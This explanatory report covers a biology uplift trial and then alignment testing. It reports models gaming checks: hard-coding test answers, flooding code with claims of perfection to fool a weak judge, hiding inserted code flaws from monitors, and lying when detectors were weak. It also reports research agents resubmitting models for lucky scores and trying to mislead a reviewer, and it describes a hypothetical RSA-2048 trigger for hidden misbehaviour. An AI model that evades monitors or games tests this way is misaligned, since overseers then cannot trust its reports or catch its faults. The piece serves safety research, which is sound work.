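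They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. It estimates that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This analysis was post hoc, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

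The evidence is therefore consistent with no benefit, a modest benefit or roughly a doubling. It makes a very large effect on the average novice less likely, though some people might have expected one from models that outperform experts on tests.

### Overstated danger or a late answer

The trial may show that cheap tests overstate practical danger. Experts write the questions in technical language, and the tests grade only the model's answers. A beginner also has to ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the instructions by hand. The tests may therefore measure the model's knowledge accurately but poorly predict what beginners can do with it.

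The trial could also understate the danger. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the model. A more skilled or determined person might get more help. But the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, and some of the tasks were simplified, so success in the trial doesn't mean someone could do the whole project alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

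The other reading is that slow trials produce results too late to guide a release. The trial ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months later. By then, developers had released newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which no participant had used.

Faster publication would not have solved this, because OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, while the trial was still running. Participants could use it only for about the last two weeks, and OpenAI had to classify the model without the results. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

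The trial was slow and expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours. At $20 an hour, their time alone would cost about $450,000. Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical, and a trial large enough to detect a doubling would cost more than four times as much.

Both readings can be true, and developers can still use a slow trial to interpret faster tests. If they ran several trials and gave the same models the question tests, they could learn how much more a higher-scoring model usually helps a beginner. One trial isn't enough, and the relationship may change as people get better at using the models. Tracking intermediate steps would make later trials more informative, since many more people complete a step than the whole sequence.

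The harm from delay also depends on which way the early test errs. If it overstates the danger, the developer can add safeguards at release and relax them when a trial shows they are unnecessary, though biologists with legitimate questions face more refusals until then. If it understates the danger, people may already have misused the model by the time a trial reveals the mistake. Hong and colleagues' result is too imprecise to justify relaxing safeguards even on the models they tested, because it doesn't rule out a doubling of a novice's chances.

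## Alignment tests kept out of training

The biology trial measured what people could do with a model's help. Developers also want to know what a model would try to do by itself. An aligned model tries to do what its developers and users intend. Developers use alignment tests to look for signs of misalignment, such as lying under pressure or cheating on a task.

If a model fails such a test, its developer can train it until it passes, or discard it and train another one by a different method. Either way, the developer ends up with a model that passes, but the chance that this model is aligned can differ greatly between the two approaches.

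### Discarding a model or training it until it passes

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay about which signals developers should train on, describes an example that Matt MacDermott gave in 2025. A developer has a list of training methods, of which only one in ten produces an aligned model, and a test that is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

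| | Aligned | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 90 | 90 |
| Fail | 10 | 810 |

A developer who discards every model that fails and keeps the first one that passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned model, since half of the 180 passing models are aligned.

The developer could then penalise failure and keep training. In MacDermott's example, a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass the test. Training produces that change in the 810 misaligned models that failed, and they pass without becoming aligned. All 1,000 models now pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned returns to about 10%.

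The 50% figure follows from arithmetic, but the 10% figure depends on how training works. If training really fixes a share $r$ of the 810 models, then $100+810r$ of the 1,000 end up aligned, and training beats discarding if $r$ is above about 49%. The developer can't use the same test to measure $r$, because every model now passes it.

Discarding models that fail is expensive. Only 18% pass, so the developer has to train 5.6 models on average to get one that does. If each one cost $202,000, the amount DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, the total would be about $1.1 million.

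The 50% also assumes that each new method is an independent draw. Suppose instead that alignment is either easy, so that every method on the list works, or hard, so that none does, with a 10% chance that it is easy. A failure is then bad news about all the other methods:

| First pass comes on | Chance of alignment if methods are independent | Chance if all work or none does |
| --- | --- | --- |
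| First attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Second attempt | 50% | 10% |
| Third attempt | 50% | 1.2% |

If alignment is hard, a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a misaligned model that passes the test by luck. Averaged over the possible numbers of attempts, a model that passes has a 10% chance of being aligned, no better than if the developer had trained against the test.

Real developers also learn from each failure. Their next model is more likely to be aligned if they learn why the last one misbehaved, but more likely to pass while misaligned if they learn only how to pass the test, as can happen when developers query a leaderboard repeatedly. The Kaggle results suggest that ordinary trial and error does little to make a test less reliable, though Kaggle's public and final tests resembled each other much more than an alignment test resembles real use.

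Keeping a test out of training does not make it informative if it is poor at distinguishing aligned models from misaligned ones. For example, if only 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### When training against one evaluator spoils another

A developer could train against one alignment test and keep a second to check the trained model. In the worst version of MacDermott's example, training makes the first test useless, but passing the second would still raise the probability that the model is aligned from 10% to 50%. This works only if training doesn't make the second test less reliable. If training also teaches misaligned models to pass the second test half the time, passing it raises the probability to only about 17%.

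In 2026, researchers measured this spillover on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They gave it programming problems that it could pass by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. It earned a reward for passing, minus a penalty that depended on how suspicious one evaluator rated the attempt. Other evaluators scored the same attempts, but their scores did not affect the reward.

The six evaluators were four LLM judges and two probes. Two judges used a weak model (Claude Haiku 3, with an AUC of 0.90 on example hacks) and two used a strong one (a DeepSeek model, with an AUC of 0.99). In each pair, one judge read only the program and the other also read the model's written reasoning. One probe was for deception and the other for reward hacking. Both read the activations of an untrained copy of the model as it processed the text, so they could get worse only if the text changed.

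The results were mixed:

- Training against the strong judge made most of the other evaluators better at telling cheating from honest work. The model rarely fooled this judge.
- Training against the weak judge made the probes worse.
- Training against a probe made all the LLM judges worse, although the error bars were wide.

The researchers distinguish between evading an evaluator and degrading it. A model evades an evaluator if its cheating looks less suspicious than before. If the evaluator still rates honest work as less suspicious than the cheating, the developer only has to lower the threshold for raising an alarm. A model degrades an evaluator if the evaluator can no longer separate cheating from honest work, in which case a new threshold won't help.

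Training against one judge can make other evaluators less reliable too. In one run, a model trained against the weak judge learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This completely fooled the weak judges. It didn't fool the strong judges, but they began to rate honest programs as more suspicious too, because the model praised those in the same way. The AUC of the strong judge that read the reasoning fell from 0.996 to 0.810, and both probes did no better than chance.

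The researchers used one model and one kind of task, with a few dozen runs, and they warn against trusting any single figure for the link between two evaluators. They could not predict in advance whether training against judges would make probes better or worse. They advise developers who rely on a held-out evaluator to have evidence that it remains reliable under the training. The decline was usually gradual, so checking during the run would help, but a developer who keeps adjusting the run in response is starting to optimise for the held-out score.

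### Whether to train on warning signs

Some people think developers should never train a model against tools that inspect its thinking. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that such training favours aligned thoughts, but also unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", because developers need these tools to tell when a model is misbehaving.

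Neel Nanda, who studies model internals, objects that all training pushes a model toward some imperfect measure of what developers want. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He thinks whether to treat the two differently depends on facts that researchers have not yet established.

Bronson Schoen replies that it is important to keep an evaluator out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and internals. If the developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may now be hiding it there too. Nanda answers that there are many ways to read internals, and one may work after another has failed.

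*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some signals and reserving others for evaluation, partly because strong or varied evaluators seem harder to evade. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code, the model learned to evade a monitor that saw only the code. It also learned to evade one that saw its reasoning, by convincing it that the flaw was harmless. When Anthropic trained it against both at once, the model could no longer use its reasoning to insert flaws more successfully without alerting the monitor that saw it.

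FAR.AI ran a similar test with lie detectors, where human raters preferred lies they hadn't noticed. Reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also reduced lying. So $r$ in the earlier example isn't constant, and a better detector can raise it.

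Developers can also respond to a warning by fixing the task that allowed the cheating, leaving the flagged examples out of training, or teaching the model a general principle that covers the mistake. According to the essay, these responses should lead to less concealment than a simple penalty, though it offers little direct evidence.

### Probes that keep up with the model

Nanda was more worried about probes that developers keep retraining as the model changes. If the model moves a property to another part of its activations, a fixed probe can miss it, but a new probe could still find it. If the developer retrains the probe every few steps, the model might learn not to represent the property in any easily readable way.

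*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with harmfulness and dishonesty, using probes as the only signal for better behaviour and a KL penalty to limit other changes. Fixed probes failed in the harmfulness experiments. The models soon satisfied them completely, but their average harm score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Harmful answers became much less common with probes that the researchers updated after every training step. On 100 prompts that pressured Qwen3-14B to contradict its beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The researchers chose the checkpoints that scored highest on this test, so these gains are probably slightly overstated.

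They then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The new probes had an AUC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88–0.89 before training, and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before training. Nanda's worry therefore didn't come true in this experiment.

But the main comparison tested the probes on new examples of the same kind as their training data. It shows that the model still represents harm in ordinary examples, but not that a probe would catch harm the model had learned to disguise. The researchers also leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

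The models were also harmless in an odd way. At the selected checkpoints, they openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and a large share of the other answers were garbled. The probes had penalised harmful content without specifying what a good answer would be. In the honesty experiment, which didn't have this problem, the model's answers stayed coherent.

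### Signals that leak into training

The chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is one of the most useful signals to keep out of training. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that penalising suspicious reasoning improved behaviour at first, but too much penalising taught models to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they don't show a model's reasoning to the judge that scores the model for following their rules. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of this kind at the company.

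OpenAI has made the same mistake in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It investigated the consequences and published evidence that the models' reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

Redwood, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, is more concerned about the process than about this particular damage. Developers' conclusions about a model depend partly on it having been trained as planned. Redwood expects this to become harder to ensure as people supervise more work by AI systems that may be careless or untrustworthy. The developers' best reply is that they found and disclosed these errors and, in OpenAI's case, let outsiders examine the evidence, though outsiders still can't tell how many errors remain undiscovered.

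### Models that recognise a test

Even a test that never leaks into training can fail if the model recognises it. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Evan Hubinger, 2023) explains that this affects some tests more than others because a capability evaluation measures what a model could do if it tried, whereas an alignment evaluation measures what it would choose to do.

Developers can check whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a capability test by training it on the task and seeing whether its score rises. Hubinger thinks this works well when developers have good examples to train on, because a model would need detailed knowledge of its own training to resist. Training on an alignment test would defeat its purpose, since the developer wants to know how the model behaves without such training. A model that knows it is being tested can give the answers its developers hope for.

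Making the test more realistic helps only up to a point, because some things are much easier to check than to fake. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and nobody knows which two primes were multiplied to make it. A misaligned model could behave well until it saw those primes. It could check them with one multiplication, but no tester could produce them to trigger its bad behaviour. More generally, a model can treat every situation as a test unless it has very strong evidence otherwise.

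In MacDermott's example, suppose the developer hasn't trained on the test, but half of the misaligned models recognise it and always pass, while the other half still pass 10% of the time. Misaligned models then pass 55% of the time, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to about 15%. If all misaligned models recognise the test, the chance falls to about 9%.

Hubinger therefore concludes that a good result on such a test is trustworthy only if there is some other reason to believe the model isn't gaming it. His argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often real models do this. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. The version of Claude Opus that Anthropic trained in flawed environments behaved worse when the researchers made the grader obvious.

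In 2023, Hubinger thought developers could mostly manage without reliable alignment tests, because the models of the time weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason gets weaker as models improve. He hoped that tools for understanding a model's internals would eventually provide the missing evidence about alignment. Probes are a simple example, but a probe finds only the property its developers trained it to find.

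### Automated researchers and their hidden tests

Anthropic has tried to build these precautions into a system that automatically searches for alignment methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and saw its score. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training hardware.

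The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model had closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

It then took the geometric mean, which drops sharply if a method does poorly on even one benchmark. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%. If any benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero.

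The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on, but they never saw the test questions. Two other evaluators were better protected:

- **A held-out benchmark** tested the same kind of failure with new material. The agents didn't know which benchmark it was, and its data sat under a separate user account that they couldn't read.
- **Petri**, an automated audit, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent new scenarios and hold conversations of up to five turns with the model. Another copy of Sonnet then rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

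For all ten problems, the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. But results from optimising for a single benchmark did not carry over, so using several sources seems to matter.

Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to audit with Petri. They acknowledge that this made the benchmark a validation test for that choice and left Petri as the final test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost all the Petri audits. This is good evidence that the agents had not just learned to pass particular benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar failures, because the held-out benchmarks and the audits targeted the same kind of misbehaviour as the original benchmarks.

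The check for side effects was weak. It rejected a method only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Each test had 200 to 300 questions, so the check could miss a drop of about 10 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their code. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported method. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed tricks that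 an independent monitor would have caught.

In the most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions. The best one scored 65% on Petri, close to the 72% of the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. But this experiment had the weakest test, because this time Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score itself.

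The first report was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and covers only "well-characterized" failures. Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they don't, a developer would have to repeat the alignment tests after every later stage of training, and each time could start optimising for the tests.
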